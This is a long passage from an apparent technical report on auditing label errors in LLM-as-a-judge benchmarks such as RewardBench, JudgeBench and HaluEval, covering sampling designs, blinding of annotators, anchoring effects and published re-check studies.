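To estimate the judge's true accuracy, a team must also re-check some pairs where the judge and the label agree. The FDA describes two workable designs: a random sample of all cases, or every disagreement plus a random sample of the agreements.

| Pairs re-checked | What they can estimate | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all pairs | Label error rate and the judge's true accuracy | Most of the failures (100 random pairs would include about 12 of the 124) |
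| All disagreements | Share of failures with a wrong label, and the gap in accuracy between judge and labels | The judge's true accuracy and the label error rate |
| Random sample of agreements (controls) | Share of agreed pairs with a wrong label | The failures |
| All disagreements plus random controls | All of these | Little, if there are enough controls |

Disagreements are enough to measure the gap in accuracy between the labels and the judge, because pairs that both get right, or both get wrong, don't affect it. In the example, the labels lead the judge by (97 − 27)/1,000 = 7 points, which matches their true accuracies of 97% and 90%. Two judges can be compared in the same way, and *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used this as the main measure in a blinded audit of 183 items. Random mistakes by the re-checker shrink the measured gap, from 7 points to 4.2 at a 20% error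 rate.

The FDA is more cautious. It says that discrepancies can show which of two tests is right more often, but not by how much. It is concerned with sensitivity and specificity, which can't be calculated without knowing how many people are really ill. A difference in accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can be calculated without that information.

With controls, a team can estimate the judge's accuracy itself. In the example, the formula is

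Accuracy ≈ (disagreements decided for the judge + 876 × share of controls whose label is right) / 1,000

The number of controls strongly affects how precisely the team can estimate the judge's accuracy. Suppose the team re-checks all 124 disagreements perfectly and finds no wrong label among 20 controls. At 95% confidence, up to 14% of the 876 agreed pairs, or 122 pairs, could still be mislabeled, so the judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 78.1% to 90.3%. If the team finds no wrong label among 200 controls, the limit falls to 1.5%, or 13 pairs, and the judge's accuracy is between 89.0% and 90.3%. Re-checking 324 random pairs instead would take the same amount of work, but an accuracy estimate from that sample alone would have a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points.

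Li and colleagues used 20 controls across three benchmarks. That is enough to notice annotators who reject nearly every label, but not enough to estimate how many wrong labels the judges agreed with.

For the label error rate, a random sample of a few hundred pairs is a reasonable minimum. If 3% of the sampled labels are wrong, the 95% interval depends on the sample size as follows, using the score method that FDA uses in its examples:

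| Random pairs re-checked | Wrong labels found | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| 300 | 9 | 1.6% to 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 2.1% to 4.3% |

Three hundred pairs are therefore enough to distinguish an error rate of 3% from one of 10%, but not from one of 5%. The intervals are calculated for a benchmark much larger than the sample, and they would be narrower if the sample made up a sizeable part of the benchmark.

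Few dataset builders do even this much. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18% of the publications with human annotation reported an error rate. Of the 80 rates it examined, 64 came from a subset of the data, and almost all had very wide confidence intervals. One team inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%, for which the score method gives an interval of 4.4% to 10.1%.

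A builder who only wants to know whether the labels are good enough can check fewer items. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) recommend acceptance sampling, a quality-control method in which an inspector accepts or rejects a batch based on the number of errors in a sample. They report that it can cut the required sample by up to 50% with the same statistical guarantees. The simplest rule is to accept the labels if 59 random pairs contain no errors, which rules out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. But a benchmark with 3% wrong labels would pass only about 17% of the time, so a practical rule needs a larger sample and must allow a few errors.

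### Choosing annotators and hiding the answers

So far we have assumed that the re-checker's mistakes are random. Mistakes that favour the judge inflate its score further, and they are likely if the annotators lack the expertise to check an answer, because a fluent wrong answer can fool them as it fooled the judge.

When a question has a definite answer, annotators should work it out before they read the responses. In the JudgeBench problem about the hawk's prey, an annotator who can calculate the length of the path finds that both responses are wrong, but one who can't will probably pick the response with the tidier working. Li and colleagues allowed reference material, calculators and code, but banned LLM assistants and the benchmarks' label files.

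Annotators should see the prompt, the two responses, any evidence the judge had and the instructions it followed. They should not see the gold label, the judges' verdicts or explanations, or whether the pair is disputed. Otherwise, they may accept a suggested answer because it is plausible, without looking for a better one.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured anchoring in a pre-registered experiment in which 410 annotators tagged quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some annotators saw tags suggested by a language model, while a control group saw none. Those who saw suggestions mostly accepted them, and the model's measured performance rose significantly when their labels served as the answer key.

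The suggestions made annotators more confident but no faster, so their speed would not have revealed the anchoring. Simple comprehension questions would not have revealed it either, because annotators failed them about as often with suggestions as without. Tagging themes is subjective, and an expert checking a calculation may be harder to sway. But a judge's written explanation may be more persuasive than a bare tag. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), adjudicators saw the original label and two models' reasons, so anchoring may account for some of the decisions in the models' favour.

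Shuffling the order of the responses is part of the same precaution. If the chosen response always comes first, annotators can learn to recognise it, and those who tend to favour the first response will tend to uphold the label. Li and colleagues used a fixed computer rule to swap the order and gave each item an opaque number. Only their analysis scripts read the file that linked the numbers to the original items.

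Controls also help with blinding. Annotators who know that every pair is disputed may look for reasons to overturn labels. Mixing in controls that look the same keeps annotators from assuming that any particular pair has a problem, though they may still guess if there are only a few controls.

### Indecisive outcomes

In some disputed pairs, neither response is better, but if an annotator has to pick one, the choice will look as firm as any other. If 40 of the disputed pairs are ambiguous and annotators choose at random, they will agree with the judge on about 20, and those pairs will count as labeling errors in the benchmark.

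Li and colleagues let annotators answer "both acceptable", "neither acceptable" or "cannot determine", and grouped these as a single indecisive outcome in the main analysis. Recording the three separately is useful because they need different fixes. A pair with two acceptable responses should be removed from the test, a pair with two bad ones needs a new response, and a pair nobody could decide may just need a better-qualified annotator.

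Dropping indecisive pairs from the score would be a mistake. The FDA warns that discarding unclear medical test results will probably bias the performance estimates, and it suggests calculating performance twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. A judge's score can likewise be calculated twice, counting indecisive pairs first as correct and then as incorrect. If 40 of 1,000 pairs are indecisive, the two scores give a range four percentage points wide.

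### A second pass and a final decision

One annotator's decisions don't show how many of them are wrong. If two people label the pairs independently, their disagreements show which cases are difficult, and a third person can settle those. If each of them errs on 20% of clear-cut pairs, and their errors are independent, the first two will both be wrong on 4% of these pairs and will disagree on 32%. The third will get 20% of those disagreements wrong, which is 6.4% of all the clear-cut pairs, so the final error rate is 10.4%. In the 1,000-pair example, this would lower the judge's inflated score from 91.7% to 91.0%.

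Replacing the second person with an LLM saves money, but the LLM may share the judge's mistakes. In the worst case, it always agrees with the judge. When the first annotator wrongly sides with the judge, the LLM agrees and nobody checks the pair again. When the annotator rightly rejects the judge's choice, the LLM disagrees and the pair goes to the third person, who has a 20% chance of getting it wrong. Only decisions against the judge are checked again, so the re-check has the same flaw as discrepant analysis. The judge's score rises to 93.7%, about as high as with coin flips and two points higher than with one annotator alone.

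Li and colleagues planned two human passes but replaced the second with an LLM, Claude Fable 5.1. They used it only to flag differences, which one of the authors then decided, and they caution that it may share the failures of the judges under study. One way to reduce this risk is to send the person who decides a random sample of the cases on which the human and the LLM agree, mixed with those on which they differ.

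The person who settles differences should be as blind as the first two. Li and colleagues' adjudicator had seen the overall results so far, but not the labels or verdicts for individual items. A model being tested should have no vote. Atasoy and colleagues included both models in the vote that broke ties, so each model's vote could affect its own score.

### Fixing the protocol in advance

A team that sees the results as they come in can unintentionally keep re-checking until the answer looks right. It can also wait until it has seen results to decide whether "both acceptable" counts in the judge's favour, or send only surprising decisions to a third person. Each choice may seem reasonable, but together they can push the score in the direction the team expected.

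Before anyone sees a pair, the protocol should fix the sampling rule, the number of items, the annotators' instructions, how to treat indecisive outcomes, how to settle disagreements and which main result to calculate. If the plan changes, a dated list of amendments lets readers judge whether the change mattered. Li and colleagues published such a list with their protocol, including the switch from a second person to an LLM.

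The published results should include the judge's score on the original labels. They should also give the number of re-checked pairs decided for the judge, for the label and for neither, with disagreements and controls counted separately. A corrected score can be included if it also covers the controls. If the team re-checked only disagreements, the corrected score is at best a test of how much the original score depends on doubtful labels. Li and colleagues present their corrected score this way.

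## What re-checking found on RewardBench and JudgeBench

Li and colleagues re-checked failures on three benchmarks to find out why two judges, JEV and GPT-6 Astra, got different scores. JEV is a commercial product that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no explanation. GPT-6 Astra is an OpenAI reasoning model that costs about 277 times as much per judgment. It scored 14.6 points higher than JEV on JudgeBench, and bad labels could have produced part of that gap.

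The team started from 990 items: 400 pairs from RewardBench, all 350 from JudgeBench, and 240 items from HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting hallucinations (claims that a model has made up). Each HaluEval item has a question, a passage of evidence and one answer, and the judge decides whether the evidence supports the answer. The team re-checked all 163 items that at least one of the two judges failed. On 108 of these, one judge matched the label and the other didn't, and on 55 both failed. Another 20 items, on which both judges matched the label, served as controls.

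One member of the research team, who knew the purpose of the study but saw no labels or verdicts, decided all 183 items. Claude Fable 5.1, standing in for the planned second person, differed from the annotator on 39 items, and one of the authors settled those. These are the final decisions:

| Items | Decision | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judges disagree | For GPT-6 | 17 | 57 | 8 |
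| | For JEV | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| | Indecisive | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Both judges fail | For the label | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| | For the judges | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| | Indecisive | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Controls | For the label | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| | Indecisive | 0 | 2 | 0 |

### Real mistakes and open questions on JudgeBench

Bad labels don't explain JEV's low score on JudgeBench. Of the 69 pairs on which the judges disagreed, the team sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one. The split was 27–0 on reasoning, 9–0 on coding, 7–0 on mathematics and 14–1 on knowledge questions. Using these decisions instead of the benchmark's labels increases GPT-6's lead from 14.6 points to 16.0 (95% interval 12.3 to 20.0).

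The audit relied on only one annotator and one author, but the margin is wide. The annotator and Claude differed on 15 of the 91 JudgeBench items. Even if the author had wrongly decided all 15 for GPT-6 instead of JEV, GPT-6 would still lead by 42 to 16. The labels, which come from answer keys and automatic tests, provide independent support. They agreed with the team's decision on 57 of the 58 pairs that the team decided for one judge or the other.

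Sorting the failures by judge gives a different picture of the two. The 15 pairs that both judges failed appear in both rows.

| Judge | Failures on JudgeBench | Judge was wrong | Label was wrong | Indecisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 75 | 60 | 1 | 14 |
| GPT-6 | 24 | 5 | 2 | 17 |

80% of JEV's failures were real mistakes, compared with 21% of GPT-6's. The formula for wrong labels among failures predicts that real mistakes make up a larger share of a weaker judge's failures than of a stronger judge's. On JudgeBench, though, the problem is mostly ambiguity. Only 2 of the 84 disputed labels marked the worse response as better, while 21 pairs ended without a decision.

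GPT-6 is therefore close to the highest meaningful score on this benchmark. If it corrected its five confirmed mistakes, it would score 94.6%. It could score higher only by matching labels that the team overturned or could not settle.

The way Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench may explain why it has few wrong labels and more ambiguous pairs. They kept a question only if at least one of GPT-4o's responses matched the answer key and at least one did not. If the key is wrong and GPT-4o reliably gives the true answer, every response fails the check and the question drops out. But if a question has two defensible answers, GPT-4o may alternate between them, and the question stays in. This would fit the ten indecisive pairs that both judges failed. The team found both responses acceptable on six pairs and neither acceptable on two, and could not reach a decision on the last two. Testing this explanation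 would require re-checking the questions that dropped out.

Tan and colleagues' automatic checker sometimes rejected a correct answer because of its format, so they had GPT-4o-mini grade the responses as well and discarded those on which it and the checker disagreed. They inspected the disagreements by hand and confirmed that formatting had caused them.

The audit can't show whether ambiguous pairs are more common among failures than elsewhere. The team could not decide 25% of the disputed JudgeBench pairs, or two of the seven controls. With so few controls, the share of ambiguous pairs among those that both judges got "right" could be anywhere from 8% to 64%. On four of the pairs that GPT-6 won according to the labels, the team found neither response clearly better, so some of GPT-6's successes were probably lucky guesses.

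### Wrong labels on HaluEval

On HaluEval, most of the disputed labels were wrong. Both judges disagreed with the label on 26 of the 240 answers, and the team agreed with the judges on 24. In 23 cases, the benchmark labels an answer as hallucinated although the evidence supports it.

HaluEval supplies a correct answer and a hallucinated one for each question, so its labels are right only if the second answer is false. In a separate test on forty HaluEval questions, Li and colleagues traced some of JEV's apparent errors to "hallucinated" answers that meant the same as the correct one. The rule for constructing the pairs had failed in these cases, much as it did for the 3D-printing pair in LLMBar.

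The team also overturned four labels among the ten answers on which the judges disagreed, which brings the total to 28 wrong labels, or about 12% of the 240. All four had credited JEV. Replacing the 28 labels changes which judge is ahead:

| | JEV | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original labels | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy after replacing wrong labels | 95.8% | 98.3% |
| Failures on the original labels | 30 | 32 |
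| Failures where the label was wrong | 24 | 28 |

The corrected accuracies are probably too high, because the team checked only six of the answers that both judges got right. The change in the lead is more reliable, because the team checked every answer on which the judges disagreed. But they disagreed on only ten, so the 95% interval for GPT-6's lead is wide, from 0.4 to 5.0 points.

Wrong labels also distorted a comparison of how well the judges' probabilities matched the outcomes. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the two, so lower is better. If a label contradicts a judge's verdict, the judge scores 0.98 on that item if it was 70% confident and 1.96 if it was 99% confident. Wrong labels raised GPT-6's score more because it was highly confident more often. Across 3,000 HaluEval answers, it gave its verdict a probability of at least 90% on 2,883, compared with 2,491 for JEV.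 On the 240 answers, GPT-6's Brier score was worse than JEV's with the original labels (0.245 to 0.176) but better with the corrected ones (0.032 to 0.062).

### Two conflicting checks on RewardBench

RewardBench's results fall between those of the other two benchmarks. Of the 14 pairs that both judges failed, the team sided with the label on four and with the judges on five, and left five undecided. On the 29 pairs where the judges disagreed, GPT-6 matched the label on 17 and JEV on 12. The team also found GPT-6 right on 17 but found JEV right on only five, which widens GPT-6's lead from 1.3 points to 3.0.

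GPT-6 failed 26 of the 400 pairs, and at most nine of those failures were real mistakes. The team upheld the label against both judges on four pairs and preferred JEV's choice on up to five others.

An earlier check came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) turned 40 small chat models into reward models and evaluated them mainly on RewardBench. To check its labels, they sampled 50 tasks from those that their ten best models failed most often. Three senior PhD students specialising in language processing labeled each task, and the majority decided. Ahrabian and colleagues report 98% agreement and take it as proof of RewardBench's quality.

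The paper doesn't say what the 98% measures. Its conclusion makes sense only if the annotators' majority vote matched the benchmark's label on 49 of the 50 tasks. If the figure measured how often the annotators agreed with one another, they could all have agreed that a label was wrong. The paper also doesn't say whether the annotators could see the labels or declare a tie.

On the first reading, Ahrabian and colleagues overturned one of 50 labels, while Li and colleagues overturned five of 14. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because if labels were equally reliable in both groups of failures, a difference this large in the same direction would occur about once in 700 tries.

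The strength of the models explains part of the contrast. The reward models had at most 10.3 billion parameters, and the ten best scored between 81% and 88% on RewardBench and between 64% and 75% on its Chat Hard section. All 40 models also learned from the same small collection of ratings, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. The pairs they fail most often should therefore include many that are correctly labeled but too hard for small models. GPT-6 scored 93.5% on Li and colleagues' 400 pairs, so flawed labels should account for a larger share of its failures.

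A rough calculation suggests this isn't the whole explanation. Li and colleagues overturned at least seven of the 400 RewardBench labels. At that rate, the full benchmark of 2,985 pairs would have about 50 wrong labels. Suppose the small models failed most often on 400 tasks, including all 50 with wrong labels. A sample of 50 from those 400 would then contain about six wrong labels, and the chance of finding one or none would be around 1%. The small models may have agreed with some of the wrong labels, which would remove those pairs from the 400. But typical reward models agreed with only 38% of the labels that Land and Bikel flagged as suspect, so the expected number in the sample would still be about four.

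The two samples may also contain different kinds of pairs. For example, RewardBench's coding labels should be more reliable than the ratings behind some of its chat labels, so a sample with more code would show fewer wrong labels. Neither study breaks down its re-checked RewardBench failures by section, so this explanation can't be tested with the published figures.

The weakest part of the newer audit is the low agreement between its raters on RewardBench. Claude and the annotator made the same decision on only 58% of the RewardBench items, compared with 84% on JudgeBench and 93% on HaluEval. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.29 on RewardBench, 0.74 on JudgeBench and 0.81 on HaluEval. An author had to settle 21 of the 50 RewardBench items.

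The raters disagreed 42% of the time, the rate expected if two raters each erred at random on 30% of the pairs. If the final decisions were equally unreliable, noise could account for some of the overturned labels. Even if all nine labels on which the team reached a decision were right, a 30% error rate would lead it to overturn five or more of them about 10% of the time. Five overturned labels are too few to rule this out. The team decided for the label on all seven RewardBench controls, which suggests that it was more reliable on easier pairs.

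The 98% figure is also doubtful. Three independent annotators would each have to match the label about 92% of the time for their majority to match it 98% of the time, which is high for pairs chosen because models fail them. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built pairs of long answers by inserting factual errors into one of the two. Their annotators called 18% of the pairs ties and matched the label on only 77% of those where they chose a winner. Those annotators were not experts, and planted errors in long texts are easy to miss, so PhD students should do better on RewardBench. But if the students saw which response was labeled "chosen", anchoring could also have raised their agreement.

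The most likely explanation is a combination of three factors: small reward models make more real mistakes, the newer audit has few items and unreliable raters, and annotators in the older audit may have seen the labels. Re-reading the same 50 tasks with the labels hidden and a tie option would show how much the older procedure mattered.

Both teams at least questioned the labels, whereas researchers who examine failures usually look for what the judge did wrong. Findeis and colleagues, for example, built a judge that can search the web and run code, and read 30 of its failures on RewardBench tasks outside mathematics and coding. In nine cases, it had picked the wrong tool. In 18, it disagreed with the label whether or not it used tools, which they attributed to the underlying model's limited ability. They took the labels as given, so any mislabeled pairs that the judge got right would probably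 be among those 18.

Label errors in RewardBench matter most at the top of the ranking, where the scores are close. On 1,500 pairs, Li and colleagues found that Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, beat GPT-6 by 94.0% to 92.5%. Skywork-Reward-V2 belongs to the same family as the model that agreed with so many of the labels Land and Bikel found suspect. Replacing wrong labels raised GPT-6's score on the 400-pair subset from 93.5% to 95.2%, a larger change than the reward model's lead. Li and colleagues give corrected scores only for JEV and GPT-6, so it is unclear whether Skywork-Reward-V2 would still lead after correction.

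### JudgeBench scores since 2024

Later models provide another way to check old failures. If a much better judge agrees with the label on a pair that an earlier judge failed, the earlier judge was probably wrong.

When Tan and colleagues released JudgeBench in 2024, GPT-4o did poorly. With a simple prompt it scored 50.9%, and with a longer one, which tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing the responses, it scored 56.6%. Models that reason at length before answering soon did better, and by September 2026 two of them had passed 93%:

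| Judge | JudgeBench score | Study | Orders shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | Tan and colleagues | Both |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | Tan and colleagues | Both |
| o1-preview | 75.4% | Tan and colleagues | Both |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 80.9% | Tan and colleagues | Both |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.7% | Li and colleagues | One |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | Li and colleagues | One |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.9% | Li and colleagues | One |
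| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | Li and colleagues | One |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | Li and colleagues | One |

The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because Li and colleagues' main scores use only one order of the responses and so don't penalise contradictory verdicts. This hardly matters for GPT-6, which changed its verdict on only 0.9% of JudgeBench pairs when the order was reversed and would still score at least 92% under Tan and colleagues' stricter rule. The rule matters more for weaker judges such as JEV, which scored 78.6% with one order but chose the right response in both orders on only 74.0% of the pairs.

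The rule also makes GPT-4o's early result look worse than it was. Random guessing would score about 25% under this rule, not 50%, but Tan and colleagues call GPT-4o's score with the simple prompt no better than random guessing.

Even so, GPT-4o failed 152 of the 350 pairs with the better prompt, and GPT-6 failed 24. GPT-6 therefore agreed with the label on at least 128 of the 152 pairs that GPT-4o failed, or 84%. If GPT-6's agreement is good evidence that a label is right, the great majority of GPT-4o's failures were its own mistakes. The share could be somewhat lower, because GPT-6 will also match some ambiguous labels by luck.

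Another possible explanation for the low early scores is that GPT-4o wrote all the responses and may be especially bad at spotting its own errors. Tan and colleagues tested this by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a second set of 270 pairs. Claude's score dropped from 64.3% to 44.8% when it judged its own responses, so a model can do worse on responses it wrote. But GPT-4o did no better on Claude's pairs than on its own, scoring 53.9%. GPT-6 scored about 95% on Claude's pairs in Li and colleagues' tests, so its agreement with the labels isn't limited to responses by GPT-4o.

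GPT-4o also struggled to solve the problems itself, answering 54.6% correctly. Tan and colleagues asked four models to answer the questions directly, and each model's solving score was close to its judging score, except for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged better than it solved. A judge that can't solve a problem will often fail to see which solution is right, and that would explain the failures without any wrong labels. But solving and judging share the same answer keys, so a wrong key would lower both scores, which weakens this evidence.

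The main reason for caution is contamination, where a model has seen the test material during training. JudgeBench and its labels are public, as are the collections that supplied its questions. Tan and colleagues took the reasoning, mathematics and coding questions from LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which keep adding new questions so that models won't have seen them. But the questions they took had been public for about two years by the time Li and colleagues tested GPT-6. Tan and colleagues had already suspected contamination in the mathematics and coding parts of RewardBench, where the best models reached 97%, because developers often train reward models on one of the source datasets.

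A model that has memorised the labels will match them even when they are wrong, so its agreement with a label is not evidence that the earlier judge was wrong.

GPT-6's failures on JudgeBench are evidence that it had not memorised every label. Of its 24 failures, 19 were on pairs whose labels the team overturned or could not settle, and a model that had memorised every label would have matched those too. But GPT-6 may have seen some of the questions before, and it is impossible to tell which ones from the scores alone.

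Human decisions avoid this problem because the annotator worked without seeing the labels. For 60 of JEV's 75 failures, the team confirmed that the label was right and JEV was wrong. This is direct evidence that a judge scoring in the high seventies on JudgeBench fails mostly because of its own mistakes, and it makes the same conclusion about GPT-4o more plausible. However, the team re-read only seven of the 266 pairs on which both judges matched the label. If both judges had learned the same wrong answer from the public answer key, the audit would almost certainly have missed it.

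Li and colleagues also ran GPT-6 on 400 pairs from PPE, a benchmark whose correctness section pairs right and wrong answers to questions from five public test sets. GPT-6 scored 88.2%, failing 47 pairs. The human audit did not include PPE, so it is unknown how many of those failures are real mistakes. On JudgeBench, where GPT-6 scored higher, about a fifth of its failures were real mistakes.

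## What re-checking found in factuality, hallucination and proof grading

Much of the evidence for wrong labels comes from tests in which the judge decides whether a single response is acceptable. For example, the judge checks a summary against its source article, or a proof against a correct solution. HaluEval is one such test, and most of its disputed labels turned out to be wrong.

These tests apply to pairs only by analogy, because a verdict on a single response depends on how strict the judge is. If an article gives a figure of 1,000.3 and a summary rounds it to 1,000, a strict judge may reject the summary and a lenient one may accept it. Both would prefer it to a summary that says 2,000. Some disagreements about single responses would therefore disappear if the judges compared pairs instead. Oversights are more likely to carry over, since a labeler who misses a sentence in the article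 can misjudge a summary in either format.

### How often the disputed labels were wrong

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) re-checked labels from four datasets in TRUE, a collection of factual consistency tests. Each item has a source text and a generated text, and the label records whether the source supports the generated text. They took 160 items from each dataset and gave them to an ensemble of four models: GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model answered four different prompts, and the average of all the probabilities gave the ensemble's verdict and confidence.

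Two of the authors then re-labeled every item on which the ensemble contradicted the label. They saw neither the label nor the ensemble's verdict. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper:

| Dataset | Generated text | Disputed labels (of 160) | Overturned | Error rate in the sample | Lower limit for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 63 | 27 | 16.9% | 11.6% |
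| BEGIN | Dialogue | 55 | 34 | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | Claims to verify | 28 | 13 | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 36 | 10 | 6.2% | 3.0% |

In one BEGIN item, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the generated text is "She is the nominee in 2016". The dataset labels this text unsupported. The ensemble classified it as supported with 98% confidence, and the experts agreed with the ensemble.

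Overall, the experts overturned 84 of the 182 disputed labels, or 46%. They agreed with each other on 75.7% of the items before discussing them and on 93.2% afterwards, so they were not guessing. The total alone could not rule out guessing, because coin flips would have overturned about 91 labels. If each expert made independent random mistakes, 75.7% agreement implies an error rate of about 14%. Mistakes at that rate would barely change the total, because wrongly overturned labels and wrongly upheld ones would almost cancel out.

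The more persuasive evidence is that the share of wrong labels rose with the ensemble's confidence. When the ensemble was more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. The average was 46%, so most of the disputed labels must have been right when the ensemble was less confident. Random mistakes by the experts can't explain this trend, because they would move the share in every group towards 50%.

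The latest version of the paper adds a similar test on SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries that both crowdworkers and experts had rated from 1 to 5. Nahum and colleagues treated the crowd's ratings as the labels and looked at cases where the ensemble differed from them by more than one point. Again, the more confident the ensemble was, the more often it came closer to the experts than the crowd did. The experts had rated the summaries years earlier, so the study can't have influenced them. But researchers who use SummEval rely on the expert ratings, so this test gives little information about errors in the labels they use.

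Re-checking with untrained crowdworkers would not have worked. Nahum and colleagues also paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to label 400 of the TRUE items, with three workers per item. The workers' agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.07.

### Wrong labels and ambiguous ones

Nahum and colleagues had to classify each item as supported or unsupported. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, allowed a third outcome and used it more than either of the others. They collected 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, each pairing a document with a statement it may or may not support. Four models checked every item, and at least one of them disagreed with the label on about 40%. Another model then checked the reasoning behind these verdicts for completeness, coherence and faithfulness, and the team kept only the 344 items whose reasoning passed.

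Five authors checked these items, two to each. They read the model's reasoning and judged whether it was correct and whether anything in the item was debatable. If both found nothing debatable, the item counted as a label error when both judged the reasoning correct, and as a model error when both judged it incorrect. After a second look at the cases where the two had differed, everything else counted as ambiguous.

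| Outcome | Items | Share of the 344 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% |
| Label wrong | 117 | 34% |
| Model wrong | 68 | 20% |

In the largest group of ambiguous items (38%), the document gives incomplete or indirect information, such as a surname where the statement has a full name. In another 30%, the wording can be read in several ways. A fifth of the items depend on outside knowledge, such as whether "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football team. A tenth are about rounding and precision.

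The ambiguous share is probably too high in one respect. The two annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of the items, and any item they still disagreed on after the second look was counted as ambiguous. Some of these items may have a right answer that one annotator missed. The share of model errors is probably too low, because the filter had already removed the disputed items where the reasoning looked faulty, which were about half of them. Nobody re-read the removed items, and the models were presumably wrong about many of them.

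Across all 1,749 items, at least 6.7% of the labels are wrong and 9.1% of the items are ambiguous. Seo and colleagues warn against applying these rates to the original benchmarks. Before the re-check, they had used a model to discard statements that looked unverifiable (about 42% of those it examined) and sampled the rest to balance the two labels.

### Adjudicators who saw the models' reasons

Seo and colleagues' annotators judged an item by reading a model's argument about it, so a persuasive argument could have swayed them. This risk is greater in the study by Atasoy and colleagues, and the published results are detailed enough to test it.

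The team compared the verdicts of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with expert labels on two sets of summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. Each model quoted the first passage it considered a hallucination, if it found one, and gave a reason. Two team members then judged cases where the models and the label did not all agree. They covered all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval, and overturned 100 of the 141 labels.

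The adjudicators' decisions depended heavily on whether a model had quoted a passage:

| Models that quoted a passage | Original label | Cases | Adjudicators found a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Consistent | 44 | 43 |
| One | Consistent | 34 | 29 |
| One | Hallucinated | 23 | 22 |
| Neither | Hallucinated | 40 | 13 |

When at least one model had quoted a passage, the adjudicators found a hallucination in 94 of 101 cases. They usually found one even when the other model's verdict and the label were both "consistent". When neither model had quoted anything but the summary was labeled as containing a hallucination, they found one in only a third of the cases.

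In SummEval, both models quoted a passage from 34 summaries that had received the top mark from all three experts, and the adjudicators found a hallucination in every one. We would expect this if the adjudicators simply followed the models, but the models may also have found real errors that the experts missed, since an unsupported phrase is easy to overlook and easy to confirm once somebody has pointed to it. Different standards could also contribute, because SummEval counts a summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it the top mark, while Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators applied their own definitions of hallucination.

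To help separate these explanations, the team could have included some control summaries in which a harmless passage was marked as a hallucination. The share of these that the adjudicators accepted would have measured how easily a quoted passage swayed them.

The study's other suspicious feature, the vote that included the models, matters less. The adjudicators disagreed on 22 cases at first, discussed them, and sent those they couldn't settle to a vote among themselves, the label and the two models. If both models opposed the label, they needed only one adjudicator's support to win. Even if the models won all 22 cases this way, reversing those decisions would reduce their wins over the label from 70 of 84 cases to 48, which is still more than half.

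If the adjudicators did follow the quoted passages, this also distorted the comparison between the models, because Gemini quoted passages more often than GPT. On QAGS-C, Gemini's accuracy rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, while GPT's rose only from 86.0% to 90.2%. The corrected scores for SummEval are even less reliable, because Atasoy and colleagues assumed that the 142 unchecked cases would turn out like the first 100.

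Atasoy and colleagues overturned 71% of the disputed labels, while Nahum and colleagues, who re-checked without seeing labels or verdicts, overturned 46%. Anchoring could explain the difference, but so could stronger models. The blind re-check is the safer evidence that factuality tests contain many wrong labels.

### Which models gain from the corrections

General-purpose models gained more from the corrections than small models trained for the task:

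| Test | Model | Original labels | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE (accuracy, %) | GPT-4 | 73 | 83 |
| | GPT-4o | 74 | 83 |
| | DeBERTa-v3, trained for the task | 76 | 73 |
| 14 fact-checking benchmarks (macro F1) | o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 |
| | R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 |
| | MiniCheck 7B, trained for the task | 73.4 | 81.2 |

Macro F1 gives equal weight to a model's performance on supported and unsupported statements. The corrected scores in the lower half of the table also exclude the ambiguous items.

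After the labels in TRUE were corrected, DeBERTa-v3 fell from second to sixth of nine models by accuracy. Nahum and colleagues had trained it on other items from the same four datasets, with the original labels, so it may have learned their errors. Their experiments support this. Reversing the training labels that the ensemble had contradicted with high confidence improved the trained models by up to 4%, whereas changing random labels did not help. But such training doesn't always make a small model less accurate on the corrected labels. A second version of DeBERTa, which had first learned from general data on whether one sentence follows from another, kept its accuracy of 87% and still beat GPT-4.

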